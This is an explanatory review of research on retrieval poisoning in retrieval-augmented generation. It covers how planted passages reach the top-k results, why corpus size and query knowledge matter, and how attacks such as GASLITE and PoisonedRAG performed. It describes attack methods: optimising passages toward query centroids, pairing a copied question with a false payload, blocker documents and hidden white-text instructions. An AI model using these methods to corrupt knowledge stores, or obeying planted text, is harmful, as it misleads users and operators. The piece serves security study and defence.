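# When retrieval poisoning works: corpus size, knowledge of queries and embedding similarity

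## How a vector store is searched and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document store before it answers each question. The store may hold Wikipedia articles, a company's manuals, customer-service records or pages from the open web. An operator can keep the answers current by updating the documents, without changing the model. Developers also use RAG to reduce invented answers and to let users trace a statement to its source.

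Anyone who can add text to the store has some influence over the answers. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting passages for the system to retrieve in response to chosen questions. Most of the research on attacking RAG is about this kind of attack. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack, and in 42 of them the attacker begins by corrupting the knowledge source before any retrieval. How easily such attacks work outside a laboratory is less settled, and depends largely on how the search works.

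### From documents to ranked passages

Before any query arrives, software cuts each document into chunks, the passages that the system will later search. Together these chunks form the corpus. Small chunks allow finer matching but, according to *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026), very small ones fragment the text. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, while semantic chunking compares neighbouring sentences and cuts where the meaning shifts. Many systems also let consecutive chunks overlap, which preserves context but makes the index larger.

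OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its hosted search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 400. At those settings, a file of 4,000 tokens becomes nine chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. One uploaded document therefore usually adds several passages, so the number of documents used in an attack can understate the number of passages added.

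An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 numbers per chunk by default. Developers often train embedding models on pairs of questions and matching passages, so that a question and its matching passage get similar lists. The vector store keeps each list alongside its text.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores its similarity to each stored passage, usually with the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results: q·p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, where q is the question and p is the passage. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only their direction counts. The system then passes the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, to the language model. OpenAI's search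 returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50.

The company's guide scores three short texts against the question "When did we go to the moon?" The table paraphrases these texts and adds a fourth, planted passage with a score invented for illustration.

| Passage | Embedding similarity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 | 65% | 0% |
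| Planted: gives a wrong year for the landing | 60% (assumed) | not computed |
| Names Neil Armstrong as first man on the moon | 43% | 27% |
| Praises a moon cake | 28% | 40% |

With k = 2, the model would have received the landing date and the sentence about Armstrong if nothing had been planted. The planted passage displaces the Armstrong sentence, so the model receives two conflicting dates. To be retrieved, the planted passage only had to beat the Armstrong sentence's score of 43%. With k = 1, it would have failed because it would have had to beat the landing date's 65%.

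The last column is a crude stand-in for keyword search, and it puts the moon cake first and the correct date last. Ranking by embeddings, known as dense retrieval, avoids that mistake because it can match texts that share few words or none. The standard keyword formula, BM25, is subtler than raw overlap but still works on shared words. For each word of the question it adds this amount to a passage's score:

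rarity × f × (a + 1) / (f + a × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, M is the average passage length in the corpus, and a and b are constants set by the operator. Rare words add more to the score, a word adds less in a long passage, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. A passage with none of the question's words scores zero, even if its meaning is close to the question's.

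This changes what an attacker has to write. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, an early attack on dense retrieval, found that their passages fooled no queries at all once BM25 did the ranking. (A planted passage that does contain the question's words is another matter.)

Commercial products tend to combine search methods. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the user's question, splits complicated questions into several searches, runs keyword and embedding search together, and then applies a reranker, a second model that rescores and reorders the first results. A passage that ranks first on embedding similarity alone may therefore rank lower in the final results. The search text may also differ from what the user typed. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tool shortens a polite request for the height of the main office building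 to four words.

### What the attacker adds, and to what end

Retrieval poisoning leaves the embedding model and the language model as they were. That separates it from the poisoning of training data, where an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns and then depends on somebody training on them. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, point out that this is hard to do to a system whose models come from a company such as Meta or Google. A planted passage, by contrast, can take effect as soon as the store has indexed it. It affects only the questions that retrieve it, though, and an operator who finds it can delete it. (OpenAI warns that content from a removed file may linger in search results for a short while.)

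The standard catalogues of AI security risks put this attack in different categories. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for vector and embedding weaknesses, but the second, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, also includes data poisoning among its examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read. Zou and colleagues treat prompt injection as a different attack because their passages contain false statements, not commands. Someone checking whether a risk register covers this threat should probably look under all of these names.

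A poisoning attack succeeds only if the poisoned passage reaches the top-k results and the model then acts on it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The two requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but would not carry the attacker's message. Published attacks therefore tend to combine a query anchor, which makes the passage resemble the target question, with a payload, which carries the attacker's message. Zou and colleagues design the payload so that the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted passage is its *only* context. This is a lenient standard, because in a working system the context usually includes clean passages too, and only a test of the whole system can show which of them determines the answer.

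Other researchers have focused on the payload and assumed it would be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier work on injected instructions for avoiding "the hardest step", getting the text retrieved, and reports that natural questions rarely retrieve such text unless the attacker has optimised it for retrieval.

The attacker's aim determines what counts as clearing the second hurdle. One aim is a false answer, such as that a company faces bankruptcy when it does not. Another is to inject an instruction. OWASP describes a job applicant who hides a command in white text on a white background so that a screening system recommends the applicant. NIST notes that injected instructions can also make a system leak private data. A third aim is denial of service. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single "blocker" document can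 stop a system from answering a particular query, ostensibly because the system lacks the information or because an answer would be unsafe.

### What the attacker knows and controls

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has write access, meaning some way to get text into the store. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites and company insiders, and cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The usual threat model also limits what the attacker can change. In *ShieldRAG*, a paper on defences by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), the attacker cannot alter users' queries or the parameters of the retriever or the language model. Other assumptions vary between papers, and a reported success rate means little unless those assumptions are known.

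Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, assume the attacker cannot read the corpus, because corpora such as Wikipedia change all the time. Zou and colleagues make the same assumption, whereas Wei and colleagues let the attacker read it. An attacker with read access can see which clean passages compete with the poisoned ones, and otherwise has to guess.

Attackers' knowledge of the embedding model varies just as much. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how a change of wording moves a passage's embedding. This assumption is plausible because many operators use public models. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG product from NVIDIA whose default retriever anyone can download. Papers define "black-box" differently. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker can neither see the retriever's weights nor send it queries. In *Overcoming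 the Retrieval Barrier*, the attacker has no access to the weights but can submit texts to the embedding model through its public interface, which allows a good deal of trial and error.

Then there are the queries. An attacker has to anticipate the query distribution, the range of questions that users ask and how often they ask each one. Ben-Tov and Sharif separate three levels of knowledge:

- The attacker knows the exact target questions.
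- The attacker knows the topic, such as a public figure, and has a sample of questions about it. The planted passages must also catch questions on that topic outside the sample.
- The attacker has a sample of questions on all sorts of subjects and aims at users in general.

They consider knowledge of the topic the most realistic case, because an attacker usually wants to promote something on a particular topic. Much of the literature assumes that the attacker knows more than this. Xu and colleagues count 33 of the 64 attack papers as fixing the target in advance and assuming that the attacker knows it. The other 31 aim at unknown future queries or at records that the attacker discovers during the attack.

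### How researchers count success

Exposure at k is the share of target queries for which at least one poisoned passage appears in the top k. It measures the first hurdle only. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target queries for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted, so it covers both hurdles. A little arithmetic connects them:

ASR = E × A + (1 − E) × B

E is exposure at k. A is the share of exposed queries that produce the attacker's output, and B is the share of unexposed queries that produce it anyway because the model makes the same mistake unaided. Suppose an attack on 100 questions gets a poisoned passage into the top k for 80 of them, the model gives the attacker's output in half of those cases, and B is zero. Exposure is then 80% and ASR is 40%, so treating exposure as the rate of wrong answers would overstate the damage by a factor of two.

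The opposite mistake, taking a low ASR to mean low exposure, is arguably worse for a defender. ASR can be low while exposure is high, in which case only the language model is preventing the attack from succeeding. Replacing it with a model that is more easily misled may then raise ASR sharply, even if the store hasn't changed.

Exposure and attack success rate (ASR) are easy to confuse because the papers use the terms differently. Zhong and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean exposure at k, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call appeared@k. Zou and colleagues use ASR to count answers that match the attacker's target. Wei and colleagues also require that the response not support the correct answer, so a reply that hedges between the two counts as a failure. The two measures can also differ in practice. Zou and colleagues found that passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method, which were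 built for retrieval, were ineffective at making a model give a chosen answer.

The value of k needs checking too. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* measures exposure at k = 5, Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly at 10, and Zhong and colleagues at 20. For a given ranking, raising k can only increase exposure or leave it unchanged, so the same attack can look stronger at 20 than at 5.

Two more numbers describe how much poisoned text the attacker inserts. The poison budget is the number of poisoned passages, counted either in total or per target query. Zou and colleagues inserted five per question, so an attacker with 20 target questions would need 100. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned passages as a fraction of the whole corpus. Five passages added to the 2,681,468 clean texts in one of their test corpora are about two in a million, while one poisoned passage added to five clean ones is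 a sixth of the corpus. Neither number is enough by itself to calculate the odds of retrieval.

### Three claims to test

Three conditions commonly given for successful retrieval poisoning are plausible but vague enough to mislead: the corpus is small, the attacker knows the queries, and the planted text is very similar to those queries.

The claim that larger stores take more poison to attack often rests on demonstrations. In *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, aminerj reported a 95% success rate in a home-built test against a store of five documents, called this the best case for the attacker, and expected a mature collection to require proportionally more poison. The amount needed may instead depend on how many clean passages address the particular question, and a large store may have few of those.

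An attacker may need to know the exact wording of the queries, their topic, or only the general kind of thing people ask. These differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain, and an operator can keep some of them private more easily than others.

The claim about similarity is true almost by definition in a store that ranks only by similarity. It is still unclear how close a passage must be to the query, whether an attacker can get that close without access to the embedding model, and whether a passage written to be close to the query can still carry a message that the language model will act on.

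## Theory: what an injected passage must beat

For any given question, the clean passages in a store set the score that a poisoned passage must beat to reach the language model. Corpus size, knowledge of the queries and embedding similarity all affect whether poisoning succeeds through this comparison.

### The rank condition

Rank the clean passages by their similarity to a question q and take the score of the k-th best, s_k(q). Leaving ties aside, a single poisoned passage p enters the top k exactly when

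s(q, p) > s_k(q)

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* calls the right-hand side the corpus competition level, and Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, call it "the bar". (The inequality printed in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* uses the clean passage at rank k + 1, which is one place too lenient, but the paper's verbal definition matches the one given here.) Each question has its own competition level, even within one store. A company's manuals may answer one question in ten places and another nowhere, so the same store can be hard to poison for the first and easy for the second.

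Placing several poisoned passages in the top k is harder than placing one. To place j of them, the attacker needs the j-th best poisoned passage to beat the clean passage at rank k − j + 1. With k = 5, one poisoned passage must beat the fifth-best clean passage, three must all beat the third-best, and five must all beat the best. Pathak and Sharma's formula for captured places counts every poisoned passage that beats the k-th clean one, so it gives an upper limit whenever some clean passages score higher than the poisoned ones.

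The condition does not include the poisoning rate. Adding a million passages on unrelated subjects lowers the rate but hardly changes the threshold an injected passage must beat for q. That threshold may fall sharply if the operator deletes the five passages that answer q, even though the rate stays practically the same. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) distinguishes rarity in the corpus from dominance in the retrieved context. In its main set-up, k is 5 and the attacker injects three passages, which form a majority of what the model reads if all three are retrieved. The rate does matter when someone looks for poison by random sampling. With five poisoned passages among 2.7 million, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of containing one.

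### How corpus size moves the bar

A simple model illustrates the effect of size. Suppose a store contains nothing relevant to the question, and its passages' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With k = 5, the bar is roughly the score that 5/N of the N passages exceed. For 1,000 passages, that fraction is 0.5%. The top 0.5% of a normal distribution starts 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the bar is 0.20 + 2.58 × 0.08 = 0.41.

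| Irrelevant passages | Standard deviations above the mean | Fifth-best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 3.29 | 0.46 |
| 1 million | 4.42 | 0.55 |
| 10 million | 4.89 | 0.59 |
| 100 million | 5.33 | 0.63 |

Growing the store from 1,000 passages to 10 million raises the score an injected passage must beat by about 0.18. Adding five relevant passages, each scoring 0.82, to the 1,000-passage store raises it from 0.41 to 0.82, an increase more than twice as large. With only irrelevant passages, the store would need to hold about 10¹⁵ of them before the score to beat reached 0.82.

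An injected passage has a lower score to beat when the store has fewer than k relevant passages. If k = 5 and only four passages are relevant, the fifth-highest score belongs to the best irrelevant passage, which scores about 0.45 in the store of 1,000 and 0.62 in the store of 10 million. Raising k has a similar effect. With five relevant passages in the store of 10 million, raising k from 5 to 10 lowers the score to beat from 0.82 to 0.59.

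This also affects how to read published tests. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, observe that an attack's success depends on the size of the test corpus, so they sample 10,000 passages from each dataset to compare them fairly. This equalises size but removes most of the passages that an injected passage would have to outrank. One of their datasets, the web-passage collection MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages, so a random sample of 10,000 keeps about one in 880. If a question has five relevant passages, the sample will almost always omit all five.

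The model makes four assumptions, none of which is quite right: normal tails, independent passages, one score distribution for all questions, and a clear gap between relevant and irrelevant text.

The normal distribution cannot be exactly right in the upper tail, because it has no upper limit and a cosine cannot exceed 1. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) instead fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores of the highest-scoring wrong passages for each query. The justification is a theorem from extreme-value statistics: for nearly any starting distribution, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold approach this family of curves as the threshold rises. *Surprise* (2020) had earlier applied the theorem to lists of search results. The shape of the curve depends on a parameter ξ. Bounded scores rule out a positive ξ, which would mean a power-law tail, where a growing corpus keeps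 producing much higher scores. If ξ is zero, each tenfold growth in the corpus raises the bar by the same amount. If ξ is negative, the increases shrink and the bar approaches a ceiling. The bar might therefore rise somewhat faster than in the table, but the increase per tenfold growth cannot keep getting larger.

Assuming that passages compete independently is a worse approximation. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, calculated that if each of n − 1 wrong passages independently outranks the right one with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹. They then filled an index with random strings of letters. In one of their stronger models, at least one random string outranked the relevant passage for 2.12% of queries when the index held 100,000 strings, and for 7.03% when it held 100 million.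 If the strings were independent and P were the same for every query, a rate of 2.12% at the smaller size would imply failure on practically every query at the larger. The much slower rise suggests that a minority of queries are far more likely to fail than the rest, and that additional strings mostly outrank the relevant passage on queries where other strings already did. Yet the error rates were also far higher than the paper's formula gives for vectors spread evenly through the space, so simple models can underestimate errors as well as overestimate them.

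Clean passages also differ in how many queries they compete for. Some are natural "hubs", which according to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) appear in the results for far more queries than average, while others hardly ever appear. An injected passage may therefore have to outrank the same few hubs for many unrelated questions. *AdaWidth* (2026), a paper on shortening embeddings, accordingly distinguishes a corpus's nominal size from its "effective competition".

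The assumed gap between relevant and irrelevant text matters most in practice, because a real corpus gains nearly relevant passages as it grows. In another experiment, Reimers and Gurevych started with an index of relevant passages and added randomly chosen real ones from MS MARCO. Their ranking measure, which is 100 when the right passage always comes first, fell from 91 at 10,000 passages to 29 at 8.8 million. They point out that some of the added passages were probably good answers that nobody had labelled. This makes no difference to an attacker, because a good unlabelled answer is just as hard to outrank as a labelled one.

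Pathak and Sharma argue that the difficulty of an attack does not depend on corpus size, because the threshold an injected passage must beat depends only on how densely clean passages surround the question. This holds when the store grows elsewhere, but not when it gains passages close to the question. A large store is therefore harder to poison to the extent that it holds more good passages on the question asked. Pathak and Sharma did not test their claim directly, since their main experiments used a single store size of 100,000 documents.

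### Aiming at questions the attacker cannot see

An attacker who knows the exact question can aim at it directly. Otherwise the goal is to clear the bar for as large a share of future questions as possible, without knowing either the questions or the bars. Ben-Tov and Sharif turn this into a solvable problem in two steps. They replace the future questions with a sample of n expected ones, q₁ to qₙ. Then, because the attacker cannot read the corpus, they drop the bars altogether and maximise the average similarity:

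(1/n) × (q₁·p + q₂·p + … + qₙ·p) = q̄·p

Here q̄ is the centroid, the average of the sample questions' embeddings. The two sides are equal because adding up a vector's dot products with several others gives its dot product with their sum. Su and colleagues arrive at the same objective and describe it as maximising expected similarity. If all embeddings have length 1, the best possible passage embedding points in the direction of the centroid.

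How close that direction comes to each question depends on how alike the questions are. Suppose every pair of questions has similarity c. The dot product of any one question with the centroid is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, because the question contributes 1 and each of the others contributes c. The squared length of the centroid happens to be the same expression. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine similarity:

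√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

The table applies this to ten questions and a bar of 0.75.

| Similarity between questions (c) | Centroid's similarity to each of 10 | With very many questions | Passages needed for all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (narrow topic) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.2 (broad mix) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 5 |

One passage exceeds the similarity threshold for all ten questions on the narrow topic, but the same strategy fails for every question in the broad mix. As n grows, the similarity approaches √c, so a single ideal passage can work for any number of questions if c is greater than the square of the threshold, here 0.56. An attacker who knows the topic may therefore gain little from also knowing the exact wording.

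For the broad mix, maximising average similarity can also favour the worse passage. A copy of one of the ten questions would score 1 on that question and clear its bar, but its average similarity to all ten is only 0.28. An attacker maximising the average would instead choose the centroid, which averages 0.53 but clears no bar. For cosine similarity, this example contradicts Ben-Tov and Sharif's claim that fully maximising their objective guarantees a place in the top k. In their experiments on single topics, average similarity and exposure did rise together, as one would expect when the questions are alike.

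The effect of corpus size depends on how much the attacker knows about the queries. A broad attack scoring 0.53 exceeds the 0.41 needed among 1,000 irrelevant passages, but not the 0.55 needed among a million. A narrow attack scoring 0.91 exceeds both thresholds, so adding irrelevant passages can stop the broad attack without stopping the narrow one.

Realistic values of c depend on the embedding model. For general queries, Pathak and Sharma measured average pairwise similarities from 0.06 in MiniLM-L6, a small public model, to 0.74 in E5-large. Clean passages can also score high in a space where the vectors crowd together, so an injected passage needs a higher score to outrank them, and the high average in E5-large does not imply that one passage could capture nearly all questions. When Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the attacker's message without any optimisation, its average similarity to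 the target question was 0.685 in an E5 model and 0.016 in MiniLM, but it did not reach the top ten for any question in either model. A similarity threshold taken from one model is therefore of little use in another. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that crowded spaces are easier to attack, since crowding and vulnerability were correlated across the cosine models they tested, but they do not determine the cause.

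### Why broad coverage takes more passages

Any passage an attacker might write covers the questions whose bar it beats. The attacker wants a few passages that together cover as many questions as possible, which is a set-cover problem.

In the broad mix, a passage midway between two questions has a similarity of 0.77 to each, which is above the 0.75 threshold. A passage centered among three questions has a similarity of only 0.68 to each, and by symmetry no other position would work better for all three. Ten questions therefore require five passages. If every question differed this much from every other, the number of passages needed would grow in proportion to the number of questions, and 1,000 questions would require 500 passages.

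Real questions come in clusters, which helps the attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif group similar questions in their sample with k-means, a standard clustering method, and aim one passage at the centre of each group. They compared this with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the candidate covering the most questions still uncovered. The greedy method needs access to the corpus to find the similarity score a passage must beat for each question, yet it did better only at small budgets on some models, by about half a percentage point in one case. Keeping the corpus private is therefore unlikely to hinder this part of the planning much.

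Ben-Tov and Sharif also state that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. Their proof has a gap, because it requires every vector to have length 1 but then uses longer vectors to cover several questions at once. Even if the result holds, it matters little for security, because an attacker only needs a good set of passages, and approximate methods find one.

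Attacking a broader range of questions is generally harder, but there are exceptions. The worked example assumes cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. In a store that ranks by dot product, doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its score on every question, so a passage with a long vector can outrank others even at a mediocre angle. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product models more vulnerable, and the attack succeeded more often on models where it produced longer vectors.

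Even under cosine similarity, one item can sometimes rank first for most queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tested searches that match captions to images. A single image built from 100 random captions came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most successful natural hub came first for 102. The centroid formula allows this when the queries share a strong common direction and the clean items are relatively far from all of them. An attacker can also adjust an image in much finer steps than a text, so the result may not hold for a store of text documents.

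### From an ideal vector to a text

An attacker has to submit text and cannot insert a centroid directly. Su and colleagues warn that the best point in embedding space may not correspond to any valid text. Checking every possible text is also infeasible, since they estimate that there are about 10¹³⁵ possible passages of just 30 tokens. The passage must also contain the payload, which usually moves its embedding away from that of the question.

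Pathak and Sharma measured how much similarity is lost when an attacker must use real text instead of an ideal vector. Using BGE-large, a public embedding model, they first placed ideal vectors directly into the store, at a similarity of about 0.98 to the target question. When they searched for text to match, the average similarity fell to 0.77. The similarity to beat was about 0.68, so a single text still beat it for 92% of targets. If it had been 0.82, a text at 0.77 would have failed where the ideal vector succeeded. Calculations with ideal vectors therefore overstate the threat most when competing passages are very similar to the question.

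Much cruder text can also succeed. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested passages that joined the attacker's message to a copy of the question. Across 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, question set and message, exposure at k = 2 ranged from 58% to 100%. The paper's theoretical explanation has two parts.

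One part is a property they call orthogonal augmentation. If the embeddings of the question and the message are nearly perpendicular, adding the message to the question should shift the question's embedding roughly perpendicular to itself. A perpendicular shift leaves the dot product with the question unchanged, so the poisoned passage scores about as well as the question does against itself.

Injected passages also face weak competition. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five nearest clean passages in a collection of medical textbooks were about 70° from the question, a cosine of 0.34. Their dot products with the question were between 15% and 28% of the question's dot product with itself. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical text, the angles were 41° to 53°, so the margin over clean passages was smaller.

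The assumption of near right angles fits the data poorly. In MedCPT, even the messages least similar to the questions had a dot product with them about 70% as large as a question's dot product with itself. The shift was still close to perpendicular, at 96° to 99°. The pattern seems to hold well beyond the condition that is supposed to produce it, so it is useful but largely unexplained.

The argument also depends on the dot product. Under cosine similarity, a perpendicular shift lowers the score because it lengthens the vector. If the shift is r times as long as the question's vector, the similarity becomes 1/√(1 + r²). A shift as long as the question's vector gives 0.71, which would be too low to beat a clean passage scoring 0.75. Against the 0.34 that Contriever's clean passages reached, the shift could be 2.7 times as long and the passage would still be retrieved. In a store that ranks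 by cosine, success would therefore depend more on weak competition, and less on geometry, than the theory suggests.

Even for the dot product, the theory overestimates how often attacks succeed. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, Contriever's clean passages scored less than a quarter of what the theory predicted for poisoned ones, so nearly every attack should have succeeded, but exposure was only about 60%. Xian and colleagues had checked the perpendicular shift on texts from a different question set, MedQA, where the attack worked at least 95% of the time. They suggest that longer questions are easier to attack because the added message changes their overall meaning less. That would explain the failures on BioASQ if the messages outweighed short questions, and it would mean that an attacker with a long message needs a better anchor than a copy of the question.

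## Experiments on what the attacker knows about the queries

The geometry of embeddings suggests that one well-placed passage can be retrieved for questions across a whole topic, but not across a broad mix of subjects. To test this, researchers let the attacker study one set of questions while writing the passages, then measure how often the passages are retrieved for a second set the attacker hasn't seen. If the passages work only on the first set, an attacker has to know the exact wording of the questions in advance.

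### The first tests on unseen questions

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues took the training questions of two public datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions (whose answers are in Wikipedia), and grouped similar ones. For each group, they searched for one short passage with the highest average similarity to the group's questions. They then added these passages to the two corpora and asked test questions that they had not used in the search.

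Against Contriever, one poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 84% of the unseen Natural Questions queries. Three retrievers trained on labelled question-passage pairs were much less vulnerable. One poisoned passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of the queries on each of them, and with 50 passages, at least one did so for 19% to 34%. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the share was at least 50% on every model in that comparison.

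Most of these passages were incoherent and carried no message. When the researchers required each passage to start with a sentence of misinformation, exposure on Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. The headline figures therefore overstate what an attacker with a message to spread could have achieved by this method.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and largely confirmed the results. The big exception was Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. The 2023 paper reported its exposure to a single passage on Natural Questions as 0.5%, but the rerun found 48%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error but got no reply when they asked. The extra training evidently protected Contriever much less than the original figure implied.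 For one of the other models, the rerun found lower exposure than first reported, 7% rather than 19% with 50 passages.

The rerun's MS MARCO results deserve some caution because the test set almost certainly had 43 questions, not the 6,980 that the paper lists. All five rates from single runs are whole multiples of 1/43. With 43 questions, a different result on one question changes a rate by 2.3 percentage points.

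Li and colleagues also cut the time to produce a passage from about four hours to 15 minutes, mainly by aiming at the centroid of the questions instead of at each question. Their version did about as well as the original overall, but its results with a single passage varied widely between runs.

### From the exact question to almost nothing

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the fullest comparison, testing nine retrievers on MS MARCO at all three of their levels of knowledge. In their attack, GASLITE, the attacker has the retriever's weights and adds text to a fixed message, choosing the text to move the whole passage's embedding towards the centroid of the embeddings of the questions the attacker has.

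In the experiment where the attacker knew the exact queries, one passage was written for each of 50 questions, built around a toxic statement unrelated to the question. With the added text, the passage ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers, so exposure at 10 was 100%.

The topic-level experiment used eight nouns that recur in MS MARCO's questions, among them "Potter", "vaccine" and "mortgage". Each noun had between 116 and 494 questions. The attacker received half of each noun's questions, and the experiment measured exposure on the other half.

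At the broadest level, the attacker had 25,000 questions on many subjects, and the attack was tested on about 7,000 others. Few outsiders could obtain 25,000 genuine questions put to the system they want to attack, so Ben-Tov and Sharif understate the attacker's knowledge when they describe this as knowing "(almost) nothing".

The table gives exposure at 10 on unseen questions, rounded. Its last column replaces the planted texts with ideal vectors.

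| Retriever | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages | All subjects, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Contriever-MS | 99% | 100% | 54% | 62% |
| Arctic | 51% | 79% | 19% | 81% |
| E5 | 43% | 70% | 10% | 47% |
| ANCE | 29% | 61% | 13% | 39% |
| mMPNet | 25% | 56% | 6% | 19% |
| GTR-T5 | 17% | 45% | 3% | 11% |
| MiniLM | 12% | 38% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
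| aMPNet | 5% | 27% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Ten planted passages among 8.8 million were enough to put at least one in the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on a topic in six of the nine retrievers. The most resistant of the nine returned one for about a quarter of the questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three newer models. Two returned a planted passage for 43% and 53% of the questions, within the range of the original nine. The third, Stella, which is built on a large language model, was slightly more resistant than any of the nine, at 20%. When the test counted the top 100 results instead of the top ten, the rate was close to 100% for all nine original retrievers. This matters for systems in which a reranker picks from a long first list.

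The broad attack did worse on every model despite using ten times as many passages, so the drop between columns understates how much the missing knowledge weakened the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the broad result as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range. The two Contriever models are far above it and three others are below it, so a typical figure gives little information about any particular retriever.

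Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether the topic attack succeeded only because the two halves of each question set were nearly the same. They kept only the 30% of test questions least similar to anything the attacker had seen. Exposure fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage", so near-duplicates explain only a small part of the success. However, the researchers selected topics by noun, so every question on a topic contained the same word. It is still unclear how well the attack would work on related questions without that word, such as questions about Hogwarts that never mention Potter.

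### What ideal vectors reveal

An attack on broad questions can fail because the questions are too spread out for 100 passages to cover, or because the attacker's search finds no text whose embedding is close to the ideal point. To separate these two causes, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated a hypothetical "perfect" attack, which skips the search for text and puts a vector exactly at the centre of each group of questions.

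On single topics, the real attack achieved most of what the perfect one did for every retriever. In the broad attack on Arctic, real passages caught 19% of the questions and ideal vectors caught 81%, so most of the shortfall came from the search for text. A better search method could make Arctic much easier to attack, even if the attacker learned nothing more about its users. In the broad attack on MiniLM, even ideal vectors caught only 1.3%, so the variety of the questions protected the store, at least against 100 passages.

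(The perfect attack is a strong reference point, not a ceiling. A better way of grouping the questions might beat it. For retrievers that rank by dot product, the calculation also fixes the length of the vectors, which a real attack could exceed.)

The dataset matters nearly as much as the retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the broad attack on Natural Questions with four of the models, again with 100 passages. Exposure was higher than on MS MARCO, rising from 10% to 45% on E5, from 13% to 41% on ANCE and from 0.9% to 3.7% on MiniLM. They attribute this to MS MARCO's questions being harder to attack. Two other differences might also explain it: the Natural Questions corpus is less than a third of the size, and nearly all the models were trained on MS MARCO.

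### Carrying passages over to other people's questions

An attacker who has no sample of a system's questions might use questions from another source. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages they had made for Contriever using Natural Questions and added them to unrelated stores. Exposure at 20 was 94% for FiQA, a set of questions about finance, 97% for questions from the website Quora, and 76% for a set of scientific papers.

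They then tested whether this happened only because the new questions resembled the old ones. For each test question, they inserted only the passage for the most similar group of training questions. Exposure dropped from 76% to 29% on the scientific papers but barely changed on HotpotQA, another set of Wikipedia questions.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that overlap between the question sets does not explain the transfer. That seems right, but the transfer may reflect a weakness of one retriever, Contriever. Many of the scientific queries retrieved passages that the attack had aimed at something else, which suggests that some passages score well in Contriever on almost any subject. If so, the result gives no reason to think that general questions are a good guide to specialist ones.

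GASLITE's passages also transferred to new question sets, and did notably better on narrow ones, such as FiQA and the scientific claims of SciFact, than on varied ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that passages built from a varied sample of questions spread widely enough to cover a narrow target. This explanation is supported by the fact that questions on one subject have similar embeddings. But the narrow sets also have much smaller corpora, so the planted passages competed with fewer documents. SciFact has about 5,000 documents and FiQA 58,000, compared with over 500,000 for Quora. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a narrow subject from that of a small corpus.

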